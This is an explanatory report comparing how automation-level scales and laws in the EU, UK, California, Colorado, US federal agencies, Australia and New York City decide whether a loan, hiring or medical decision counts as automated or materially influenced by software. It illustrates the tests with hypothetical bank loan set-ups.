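Shneiderman's example of high control with high automation is a surgical robot that lets a surgeon make more precise cuts in organs that are hard to reach. Similarly, a bank's software might collect the documents, estimate the risk, show how the estimate changes if the officer corrects an entry, and send whichever letter the officer chooses. On the one-line list of 2000, that system's choice function would rank near the bottom, at level 1 or 2, which would not reflect how much the software does.

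Low human control is sometimes appropriate in this framework. An airbag has to open before anyone could approve it. Shneiderman also describes safeguards that deliberately limit people, such as one that prevents pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a sensor in the landing gear detects that the aircraft is on the ground. A bank that stops loan officers from lending above a fixed sum also limits their control, with very little automation.

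Shneiderman and Johnson's group both reject the single scale, but for incompatible reasons. Johnson and colleagues want designers to study how people and machines depend on each other. Shneiderman says that computers are not teammates and that designers should treat them as tools under human control. Johnson's group would see teamwork in the parental leave example, while Shneiderman would see something like an officer using a calculator.

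The second dimension lets a coder separate set-ups C and D by the officer's power to stop a refusal. But Shneiderman wrote for designers and gives no rules for deciding how much control a person has. An officer may have an override button, two minutes per file and a manager who discourages overrides. One coder could rate the officer's control as high because of the button, and another could rate it as low because of the manager.

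### When one number is enough

A single number is defensible when it refers to one named function. "Level 6 for choosing" means that a person has limited time to veto the machine's choice, but "Level 6" for a whole lending operation might mean the same thing or might be an average across several different functions.

One number can also show the direction of a change if everything else stays the same. A bank that moves from D to E by removing the 24-hour wait has automated the choice further. If its software gathers and analyses information as before, the whole system is more automated, however those functions are weighted. But the five set-ups do not always rank in order from A to E. Suppose the score in B comes from a large statistical model, and the recommendation in C comes from a one-line rule about income. B is then higher on analysis and C is higher on choosing, so neither is more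 automated overall.

Levels can also legitimately be used for rough public description. In *Enough Fluff*, a paper from the US aviation regulator, Kaliardos (2022) shows how much detail the SAE driving levels compress. Speed, steering and response to obstacles, each with a normal mode and a fallback, make six functions. Each may also involve judging whether conditions are suitable, which makes 12, and separating decisions from actions makes 24. A human or a computer could do each of these, and SAE fits all the combinations into six levels. Kaliardos accepts the scheme as a way for engineers to talk about cars in general, but explains that officials who approve aircraft designs don't use such categories because they need the details the categories leave out.

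Anyone comparing systems of different design, or deciding whether a particular system is acceptable, therefore needs the profile. For decisions about people, the coder should also note who can change the outcome and how, since two systems with identical profiles can leave an officer with very different amounts of control. The extra detail makes coding less reliable. If two coders agree on each function 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on the whole profile only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). But they will know which function they disagree about, whereas if two coders both report an average of 5, one may have X in mind and the other Y.

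## When does the law say that no person made the decision?

Data protection lawyers sort decisions into two groups, according to whether a person took a real part, instead of grading each function separately. If nobody took a real part, the applicant gains rights, such as having a person review the case, and the bank takes on duties. Lawmakers in the European Union, the United Kingdom and California draw this line in different places, so the same loan process can count as automated under one law but not another.

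### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using automation to evaluate personal characteristics such as creditworthiness.

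A refused loan is significant enough, since the regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The bank's case therefore depends on whether the refusal was "solely" automated. Even if it was, it can be lawful under one of the exceptions that the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists: the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has expressly consented. The bank must then provide safeguards.

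Regulators rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would let a bank escape Article 22 by having an officer sign each refusal. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, accepts that Article 22 doesn't apply when a person weighs other factors alongside the automated recommendation and then makes the final decision. But the board requires this involvement to be meaningful and not a "token gesture", according to Sourcepoint's *California CPPA adopts final ADMT regulations as Netherlands issues human intervention guidance*.

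The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) gave more detail in 2019, when British law still used the EU wording. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), reviewers need the authority to override the system and confidence that nobody will penalise them for doing so. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, the decisions may count as solely automated. Routine agreement alone isn't enough, so a low override rate in set-up C doesn't prove that the officers sign without assessing the outputs.

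### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that gives lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a consumer credit because of such a score. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, the consumer then asked for information about the logic behind the score and for the erasure of data. The dispute reached the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

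On the ordinary view, the lender that refused the loan made the decision, and SCHUFA only produced a number, as the software does in set-up B.

The CJEU took a different view in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2023) lists the conditions the Court had to apply: there must be a decision about an individual, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. It was less clear whether a score could be a decision. On this question, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of lenders refusing applicants with poor scores "in almost all cases". According to *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, by the law firm TLT, the Court concluded from this that lenders drew strongly on the score, and that the score itself therefore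 significantly affected the applicant.

The Court also saw a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, an applicant could demand an explanation of the score only from the lender, which generally wouldn't have one. The agency could explain the score but would have no duty to do so.

The Court therefore held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it generates a score of this kind and a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to Michalsons, a law firm that reproduces the holding in full, the case went back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allowed the scoring. The judgment also binds other national courts that face a similar issue, according to the CJEU press release.

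Those courts still have to decide how strongly a decision must draw on the score, because the holding sets no threshold. Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants and refuses 194 of the 200 with poor scores and 240 of the 800 with adequate scores. A coder who looks only at the applicants with poor scores, as the Court did, finds that the bank refused 97% of them. A coder who counts how often score and outcome match across all the applicants gets 75%, which is hard to describe as "almost all".

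Officers might have refused most of the same people without the score, so even the 97% figure doesn't measure the score's influence. The word "draws" suggests reliance, but the evidence before the Court concerned how often refusal followed a poor score.

The holding also concerns a score that one organisation passes to another. A bank that calculates its own scores makes the decision and has the information needed to explain it, so the gap that concerned the Court doesn't arise in the same way. For an in-house score, a coder can more safely rely on the regulators' question of whether the officer's part was meaningful.

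### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes the existing Article 22 as a general ban with exceptions and objects that the Commission wants to move away from the ban. The proposal would let a bank rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision.

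Governments were less keen. In February, the presidency of the Council, where the member states negotiate, circulated the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). A draft compromise appears to have dropped the restructuring of Article 22, according to the *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, which welcomed the change. Neither the Council nor the European Parliament had finished work on the GDPR amendments by 16 July 2026, when EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) reported that decisions would wait until after the summer.

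This argument is mostly about when a bank may use set-up E. It has little bearing on which set-ups count as automated, so a coder's grades would probably stay the same however it is resolved.

### The United Kingdom's test

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it with the more permissive Articles 22A to 22D through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Under the amended UK text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a bank can generally automate a significant decision if it informs the applicant, lets them make representations and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request. Tighter restrictions apply to sensitive data such as health records. A British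 bank therefore has less to lose than a German one by admitting that it runs E.

Article 22A also defines a solely automated decision, which the EU text does not, as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test has to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but Article 22D allows a minister, with Parliament's approval, to make regulations declaring that particular arrangements do or don't count as meaningful human involvement.

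For now, the fullest account of the word is the ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The ICO expects a reviewer to:

- assess the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome, with the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
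- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

These criteria apply to every decision about a person. Spot checks don't satisfy them, because the cases that nobody checks have had no human involvement. The ICO also tells organisations to record how a human took part in the decision. Designing the system doesn't count as taking part, because it happens long before any particular case. Entering data into the system doesn't count either.

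Timing can also determine the grade, because the person has to act before the organisation applies the decision, while it can still be changed. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's system sets credit limits in real time and a person looks at a case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO treats those decisions as lacking meaningful involvement. *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes involvement, which takes place during the decision, from intervention, a safeguard that the customer can ask for afterwards. The bank therefore stays in set-up E even if it has a good appeals process.

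The ICO contrasts the credit limits with a case in which a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO counts the manager's involvement as meaningful even though the warning is based on automatically collected data.

The ICO's draft says that a system makes a decision only if it evaluates or analyses personal information. If a shop chooses which payment cards to accept and its till rejects the others, the shop's staff made the decision. By the same reasoning, a bank that automatically refuses everyone below a fixed income could argue that its managers made the decision when they set the limit. But the ICO also lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as a significant effect, and says that designing a system does not count as human involvement. Two careful coders could therefore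 disagree about whether the bank's refusals are automated.

The ICO's guidance on automated decisions isn't final. The consultation closed in May, and the ICO's list of guidance in development gave "Winter 2026" for the final version. On 13 November 2026, *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described it as forthcoming. The ICO is keeping the previous version available in the meantime, according to *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

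A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions will follow. Arnold &amp; Porter (2026), in *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice*, expects that courts will have to take the code into account where it is relevant, which they don't have to do with ordinary guidance. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, reports that the ICO was still collecting evidence about AI agents this autumn, which will inform the code.

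### California's test

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) wrote rules for what it calls automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT). These rules are part of a wider set of regulations that took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the agency's page *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*. Businesses that use ADMT for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the ADMT rules, according to the agency's announcement *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

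PYMNTS reports that significant decisions include granting or denying lending services. The rules might still not cover many of a real bank's loans, because California's privacy statute exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law. The grades below assume that no such exemption applies.

Technology counts as ADMT if it processes personal information and uses computation to "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making. To substantially replace it means to use the output to make a decision without human involvement. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* quotes the three requirements for that involvement:

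| The reviewer must | What this means in set-up C |
|---|---|
| Know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision | The officer understands what lies behind "refuse" |
| Review and analyse the output and any other relevant information | The officer opens the file as well as the recommendation |
| Have authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis | The officer can approve the loan after disagreeing with the software |

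An earlier version went further. The CPPA (2024) draft also covered technology that would "substantially facilitate" a human decision, meaning that a person used its output as a key factor. The draft's example was a score that a human reviewer uses as a primary factor in a significant decision, which is set-up B with an officer who leans heavily on the number. The agency later dropped that wording. (Laws that grade how much weight an output carries are the subject of the next section.)

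*FSOR Appendix B*, part of the agency's final statement of reasons, responds to commenters, who disagreed about the effects of the change. Some businesses found "human involvement" too vague and feared that a reviewer would have to examine everything relevant to a case. The agency replied that reviewers don't have to analyse "all" information, but it declined to define the minimum. A coder therefore can't be sure whether an officer who reads the payslips but not the bank statements has done enough.

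Critics on the other side said that a company could escape the rules with a cursory human review. Several wanted the text to require that reviewers have enough time and resources. The agency answered that the duty to analyse the output already includes devoting the necessary time and resources, and that a business can't avoid the rules simply by self-certifying. It called the definition a "performance-based standard". On that reading, a review by an officer who has two minutes for a complicated file may fail the test, even if the officer has full authority on paper. The critics' worry is still reasonable, because the business makes the initial judgement about whether its own reviews are good enough.

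If the rules apply, the business must tell people in advance that it will use the technology, let them find out how it was used, and let them opt out. Freshfields notes that some businesses that offer an appeal to a human reviewer don't have to offer the opt-out. As in the UK, the appeal changes what the business owes the applicant, but the decision still counts as automated.

### Grading the loan set-ups

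The table treats every refusal as significant. "Automated" means that, legally, no person had a real part in the decision.

| Set-up | EU | UK, on the ICO's draft | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: software adds a credit score | Not automated if the officer weighs other factors, but an outside agency's score may itself be an automated decision | Not automated if the officer meets the criteria | Not automated if the officer meets the three requirements |
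| C: software recommends, officer signs | Automated if the signature is a token | Automated if the officer doesn't assess the case | Automated if the officer doesn't analyse the output |
| D: refusal takes effect after 24 hours | Automated in cases that nobody reviews | Automated in cases that nobody reviews in time | Automated in cases that nobody reviews |
| E: software refuses and sends the letter | Automated | Automated, with some doubt about simple fixed rules | Automated |

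The laws differ most on B. Suppose the score comes from an outside agency, and the officer understands it, spends 20 minutes on each file and is free to approve anyone, but still refuses 97% of applicants with poor scores. In California, the officer's work keeps the decision outside the rules, however closely the decision follows the score. Under the SCHUFA judgment, the agency may well have made an automated decision before the officer opened the file.

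It is less certain whether a credit score counts as a decision under British law. The ICO's draft describes a decision broadly, as a conclusion that may influence the actions people take, and a score could fit that description. But in most of the draft's examples of automated decisions, the system also settles the outcome. British courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment but do not have to follow it.

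If the bank instead orders its officers to refuse everyone who scores under 600, the officers lose their authority to change the result. B then counts as automated under the British and Californian criteria, and almost certainly under the EU guidance too. The ICO's exception for simple rules wouldn't help the bank much, even though managers chose the cutoff, because software still evaluated each applicant to produce the score.

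C has no fixed grade under any of the laws, because the legal tests depend on what the officer did before signing. Who sends the letter helped to set C's level on the 1978 scale, but it is irrelevant to these tests.

In D, the decision can be automated for one applicant and not for the next. If the software issues 200 refusals in a day and the officer properly reviews 30 of them before the window closes, the other 170 are automated. An officer may meaningfully review a file, agree with the refusal and do nothing. An absent officer also does nothing, so the bank would need a record of the review to show the difference. The ICO's advice to keep one matters more in D than in C, where there is at least a signature.

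### What a coder needs to know

A bank's policy for C might state that "a trained officer reviews every recommendation and makes the final decision". A coder who believes this will grade C as not automated in all three places, but the officers may not do what the policy says. SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* reports that the ICO found many British employers using automated recruitment were likely to be relying on solely automated decisions. Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* says that many organisations that claimed to include human review did so inconsistently or superficially. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to inconsistent use of meaningful human involvement. These findings don't show how often banks do the same, but they are a reason to treat a policy as weak evidence of what its reviewers do.

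To grade C or D properly, a coder needs facts about individual cases and about the officers' working conditions:

| Fact | Why it affects the grade |
|---|---|
| Which files the officer opened, and for how long | Cases that nobody reviewed are automated, and very short reviews may be tokens |
| What the officer examined besides the output | California requires analysis of other relevant information, and the EU guidance looks for other factors |
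| What the officer knows about the software | The ICO and the CPPA both require an understanding of the output |
| What happens to officers who disagree with it | Authority on paper means little if managers punish its use |
| When the refusal took effect, and when the review ended | A review that comes too late is only intervention |
| Who produced the score, and how often refusal follows a poor one | An outside score that lenders draw on strongly can be a decision under EU law |

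Some of these facts appear in ordinary records. Software usually logs when somebody opened a file, and a training syllabus may show whether officers were taught how the score works. It is harder to establish how officers who disagree are treated, since a manager can discourage overrides without writing anything down. Override rates help only in part, for the reasons already given. A later section covers what researchers have found by observing reviewers.

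The last row needs information from two organisations, because the bank knows how many applicants with poor scores it refused, while the agency may know only that it supplied the scores. To grade its own product under the SCHUFA judgment, an agency would have to ask every lender that buys the scores how many low-scoring applicants it refused. The same score could be an automated decision when one bank uses it and only information when another does.

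## How do rules grade an output that only informs a decision?

In set-up B, where software adds a credit score to the file, most rules on automated decisions don't apply to the bank if an officer properly assesses each case, even if the score sways every result. The main exception is the SCHUFA judgment on scores from outside agencies. Other rules apply to software if its output carries enough weight, whether or not a person makes the final decision. They may require, for example, that the output "materially influence" the decision, be a "principal basis" for it, or count for more than any other factor. A coder has to turn such a phrase into a yes or a no. Some of these rules grade software by the purpose its maker wrote down, and others by how a bank or an employer uses it, which is harder for an outsider to discover.

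### Material influence in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. An annex lists the uses that make a system high-risk, such as evaluating people's creditworthiness. But the European Commission's *Article 6* sets out an exception. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exception applies only if the provider (usually the company that made the system) intends the system for one of four kinds of task.

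The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrate the four kinds with cases such as visa files and public benefits. The table below adapts those examples to a bank.

| Kind of task | Could be exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorts scanned payslips into folders and marks exact duplicates | Labels some payslips "less useful" |
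| Improving finished human work | Flags contradictions in an officer's completed assessment | Proposes a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Shows a reviewer that a completed refusal differs from earlier ones | Replaces the refusal without proper human review |
| Preparatory task | Finds the lending rules that apply to this type of loan | Recommends refusing this applicant |

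The last row contains the most useful distinction for a coder. General information that helps an officer can be preparatory, but a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case cannot, because the European Commission treats such outputs as playing a decisive role. A coder can apply this test by looking at a sample of outputs, without finding out how much officers rely on them.

The exception doesn't apply to any system that profiles people, as the GDPR defines profiling. Sorting applicants by age isn't necessarily profiling, but predicting whether they will repay is. A credit score therefore stays high-risk even if the provider calls it preparatory. Profiling the bank's own staff also rules out the exception. Software that compares finished refusals with past ones may be exempt, but not if it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the officers who made them.

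A provider also cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts that each look harmless. If one module extracts figures from payslips, a second compares them with past loans and a third turns the comparison into a rating, the draft treats all three as a single system, provided their joint output materially influences the decision.

The officer's role makes almost no difference to the grade. According to the draft, human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, so adding a signature or a veto doesn't make a credit-scoring system low-risk. Human involvement can only help to show that the software's task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work. Under the GDPR's test for automated decisions, by contrast, the officer's work can determine the grade. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* reports that CDT Europe, a digital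 rights group, considers the draft inconsistent on this point because some of its examples wrongly suggest that human oversight can remove a system from the high-risk category.

CDT Europe also wants the guidelines to make clear that a system which materially influences decisions is high-risk even if it seems to fit one of the four exemptions. The draft is ambiguous about this because it treats the four conditions as sufficient for exemption, with no separate assessment of risk, but also tells providers to interpret them narrowly and in light of material influence. Suppose a bank's software puts loan applications in order of arrival but leaves out any with missing pages. Returning incomplete forms is one of the draft's examples of a procedural task. But if the bank runs out of money to lend before the corrected forms come back, the software has affected who gets a loan.

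Some of the Act's boundaries don't depend on how much weight an output carries in a decision. The draft excludes software that only sets the price of a loan, software whose main purpose is detecting fraud, and scoring solely for loans it considers non-essential, such as travel loans. To be high-risk, software must also be an AI system, which means that it infers how to produce its outputs. A fixed income limit written by a manager is unlikely to meet that definition. A bank could therefore use such a limit to refuse thousands of people automatically and remain outside the high-risk category, while a bank that shows its officers a statistical score falls inside it.

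Providers grade their own systems by intended purpose before selling them or putting them into use. The European Commission looks for that purpose in instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not keep a system out of the high-risk category if the rest of the marketing promotes those uses. The grade is fairly easy to check from these documents, but it describes what the provider meant the system to do. A bank that buys a customer-sorting tool and uses it to refuse loans has changed the purpose, and may take on the provider's duties.

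None of these duties applies to credit scoring yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the date the rules for the listed high-risk uses take effect, following amendments the EU adopted this year. The guidelines, which will not bind the courts even when final, are also late. The Act set a deadline of 2 February 2026, but the European Commission did not publish the draft until 19 May. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year.

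### Colorado's change of test

Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in decisions about loans, jobs, housing and similar matters. A substantial factor was an AI output that assisted in making a decision and could alter its outcome. The test never came into use. The act was due to apply in June 2026, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May.

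The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers technology that "materially influences" a decision, a phrase close to the EU's. An output must be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, including by scoring, ranking, recommending, or otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

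Lawyers disagree about whether the new test is easier to meet. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) calls it a lower bar than "substantial factor", while the legal blog Byte Back (2026) calls it narrower. The wording supports both readings. In ordinary English, a factor can be more than trivial without being substantial. But the new definition requires that an output actually affect the outcome, while the old one required only that it could alter the outcome.

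It is also unclear whether a score "affects" the outcome for an applicant whom the officer would have refused anyway. If "affects" means that the outcome would have been different without the score, the score didn't affect it. A bank could then rarely be sure whether a refusal was covered, since it doesn't know what its officers would have decided unaided. If an output affects the outcome whenever an officer uses it as a real part of the reasoning, nearly every score in B is covered. The second reading fits the statute better because the statute lists scoring among its examples without requiring proof that the score changed the outcome.

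Colorado officials have tried to settle this in draft rules, which propose two possible standards for when an output is more than a minimal factor and when to presume that it had a material influence, according to Law Week Colorado's *Colorado AG issues notice of public hearing on AI, chatbots*. A presumption would let coders start from the type of output instead of guessing what an officer would have done without it. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing for 26 October. The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules on what banks must disclose and how people can seek a review. The law's main duties begin the same day, although Davis Wright Tremaine notes that a lawsuit by xAI could delay them.

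Under the new law, a bank that uses covered technology must tell applicants so in advance. After a refusal, it has 30 days to give the applicant a plain description of the decision and the technology's role in it. In effect, the bank has to describe how much its software contributed to each refusal. "We used a score" would not show whether the score settled nearly every case or hardly any. The attorney general's rules may include standards for these descriptions. A lender can rely on the credit notices that federal law already requires if they contain the same information.

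The applicant can also ask for a human review, as far as one is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must consider primary evidence, have the authority to change the result and not simply default to the software's output. These conditions resemble the Californian and British tests of human involvement but serve a different purpose. In California, a proper review before the decision keeps set-up B outside the rules. Colorado's rules cover the bank however thorough its officers are, and require it to provide the review after a refusal if the applicant asks.

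Colorado exempts tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review, provided they produce no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. A coder can usually see whether a tool produces a score, but it is harder to tell whether a summary contains an inference. A summary that reports "three missed payments" but leaves out the applicant's parental leave could sway an officer as much as a poor score.

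### Principal basis, and a duty to disclose

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-21, which sets a test for US federal agencies. AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to credit. A system can be high-impact even if a human oversees the decision. Agencies must test high-impact systems before use, assess their impact and monitor them afterwards.

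"A principal basis" suggests that a decision can have more than one, but the memorandum gives no way to count them. A federal agency that lends to small businesses might give roughly equal weight to a credit score, a business plan and the value of the borrower's property. The score is more than a trivial factor, so it would pass Colorado's first condition. Whether it is a principal basis is unclear, because all three factors could count as principal, or none could. The memorandum reduces the difficulty by listing uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact, but an agency can still conclude that a particular system with a listed use doesn't meet the definition.

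Australia's rule applies a broad test but requires only disclosure. From 10 December 2026, under the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024, an organisation covered by the privacy law must disclose in its privacy policy any computer program that uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one. The policy must list the kinds of personal information involved and the kinds of decisions, with separate lists for those that programs make alone and those to which they contribute in this way.

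This amounts to a two-level scale. E belongs in the first list, and B and C in the second, because a credit score or a recommendation bears directly on whether to lend. Software that only files payslips is related to the decision, but probably not substantially. D is again hard to place, because the program acts alone whenever the officer stays silent. The bank loses little by disclosing D in both lists, but it might be less willing to do so if either list triggered an expensive audit.

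Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers federal departments' systems that either make or support administrative decisions, so it applies even when an official makes the final decision.

### Information for doctors

Medical software regulators have graded advice to professionals for longer than most other regulators. In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a framework that sorts software by what its information is for. Software informs clinical management if it gives a doctor background or options that won't trigger action soon. It drives clinical management if it guides the next test or treatment, for example by identifying patients who need urgent attention. It treats or diagnoses if someone will act on its information immediately or soon.

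The framework combines this scale with the seriousness of the patient's condition. The result is a category from I, the lowest impact, to IV.

| Patient's condition | Inform | Drive | Treat or diagnose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Non-serious | I | I | II |

The table shows both scales, so a reader can see why a system is in category II. The system might give background information about a heart attack or diagnose a minor rash, and the category alone wouldn't show which. "Treat or diagnose" includes a diagnosis that a doctor acts on at once, so software can reach the top column without acting on its own, in an arrangement like set-up C.

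Whether an output informs or drives a decision depends on what the doctor does next. A list of possible diagnoses only informs the decision if the doctor was going to order every test anyway, but it drives the decision if the doctor orders whichever test suits the first diagnosis listed. Manufacturers settle which category applies by stating an intended use, and a later section covers how well readers of these statements agree.

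The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to apply a different test, set by a 2016 statute. Under the statute, software that advises health professionals is not a medical device if it meets certain conditions. One is that professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on those recommendations. Another excludes software that analyses medical images, even if professionals can review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* guidance, revised in January 2026, explains how the agency interprets the conditions.

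The FDA's test therefore concerns whether the user could check the advice, not how much weight the advice carries. Applied to set-up C, it would separate banks that show officers the reasons for a recommendation from banks that don't. The ten levels don't distinguish between these banks. But an officer who can review the reasons may not do so, and clear reasons can make a wrong recommendation more persuasive.

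In its 2026 guidance, the FDA also relaxed its position on single recommendations. If only one option is clinically appropriate, the agency doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against software that recommends just that option, as long as the software meets the other conditions. By contrast, the draft EU guidelines don't count any specific recommendation about a case as preparatory, so a coder trained on one set of rules would misgrade systems under the other.

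### New York City's three limbs

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law requires employers that use certain hiring and promotion tools to obtain a yearly bias audit, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions, but only if they use machine learning, statistical modelling or a similar technique to produce a simplified output, such as a score or a ranking.

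The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined the key phrase in its rules. An employer is covered if it does any of the following:

- relies solely on the output, with no other factors considered;
- uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other;
- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

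The second limb relies on a criterion's weight, which is a poor measure of its effect. Suppose an employer gives interviews 60% of the marks and a software score 40%. Nearly all candidates get between 70 and 75 out of 100 at interview, while their software scores range from 20 to 90. The interview can separate two of these candidates by at most 3 marks (5 × 0.6), while the software can separate them by up to 28 (70 × 0.4). The software will decide most of the ranking, but the second limb doesn't apply because the interview has more weight.

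Conversely, the second limb can cover a score even when a candidate could do badly on it and still win easily. With five criteria, a score that counts for 24% is covered if the other four count for 19% each. If all five counted for 20%, the second limb would no longer apply, though who gets hired would change very little.

Many employers don't use numerical weights, and a recruiter who glances at a score and then reads a CV can't easily say which counted for more. The third limb can also be hard to apply, because it requires a conclusion to overrule. If a recruiter sees a low score first and never forms an opinion of the candidate, the third limb might not apply, though the first probably would.

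### What happened when employers graded themselves

Each employer decides for itself whether its tools meet the definition. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 published bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. Fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit, though some may not have been using a covered tool.

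But the investigators couldn't tell how many employers should have published an audit. An employer without one might be breaking the law, might not use such a tool, or might have concluded that its tool doesn't carry enough weight for the law to apply. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", since a missing audit is evidence of neither compliance nor violation. The study shows that the law produced few public audits among these employers, but not how many of them graded their tools too low.

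The New York State Comptroller later reviewed the city's enforcement in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The city department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance at the same companies. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in roughly two years. Complaints are a weak check on this law because candidates seldom know that a tool scored them unless the employer tells them, and an employer that considers itself exempt won't tell them.

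The gap between one and 17 resembles two coders grading the same systems very differently, but it is an imperfect measure of reliability. The auditors were looking for possible violations, which require less evidence than proven ones, and compliance depends on notices and published summaries as well as on how the tool is classified.

### An inventory with no high-risk systems

A 2023 California law requires the state's Department of Technology to keep an inventory of the high-risk automated systems that state agencies use. The definition covers systems that assist or replace human discretion in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, including decisions about jobs, credit, health care and criminal justice. The news site CalMatters reported in 2025 that almost 200 state bodies had responded and that none had reported a high-risk system.

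CalMatters questioned the result, pointing out that the state's prison department uses scores that predict whether people will reoffend. It also cited software the unemployment agency had used, which flagged 1.1 million claims as suspicious in 2020, about 600,000 of which turned out to be legitimate. The unemployment case predates the inventory, so it doesn't prove that the agency's later answer was wrong. The prison scores are a stronger objection, since the law specifically mentions criminal justice and covers systems that only assist.

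The state's chief technology officer, Jonathan Porat, told CalMatters that his department relied on other agencies to report accurately, and that it might not know whether or how an agency was using software the agency had contracted for. Nobody outside each agency, then, checked the grade. An agency might sincerely argue that its risk score has no significant effect because it only helps to choose a rehabilitation programme. With no published reasoning, an outsider can't tell whether the agency made that argument or overlooked the system.

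### Why self-graders choose low grades

A high grade costs the organisation money straight away, but a low one does so only if somebody checks. Suppose an audit costs $20,000 and skipping it risks $50,000 in penalties. An employer weighing only these two sums will skip the audit if it thinks the chance of a penalty is below 40%. Publishing an audit can add to the cost, because a rejected candidate may be able to cite its figures in a discrimination claim.

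The organisation also holds most of the evidence, including what its recruiters looked at and how it combined their scores. The tests leave room for judgement about how much weight the output had, so a manager who honestly believes that "our people make the decisions" will grade the tool as minor, even if those people agree with it almost every time. If several readings of "substantially assist" are defensible, a legal department will tend to choose the one that involves the least work.

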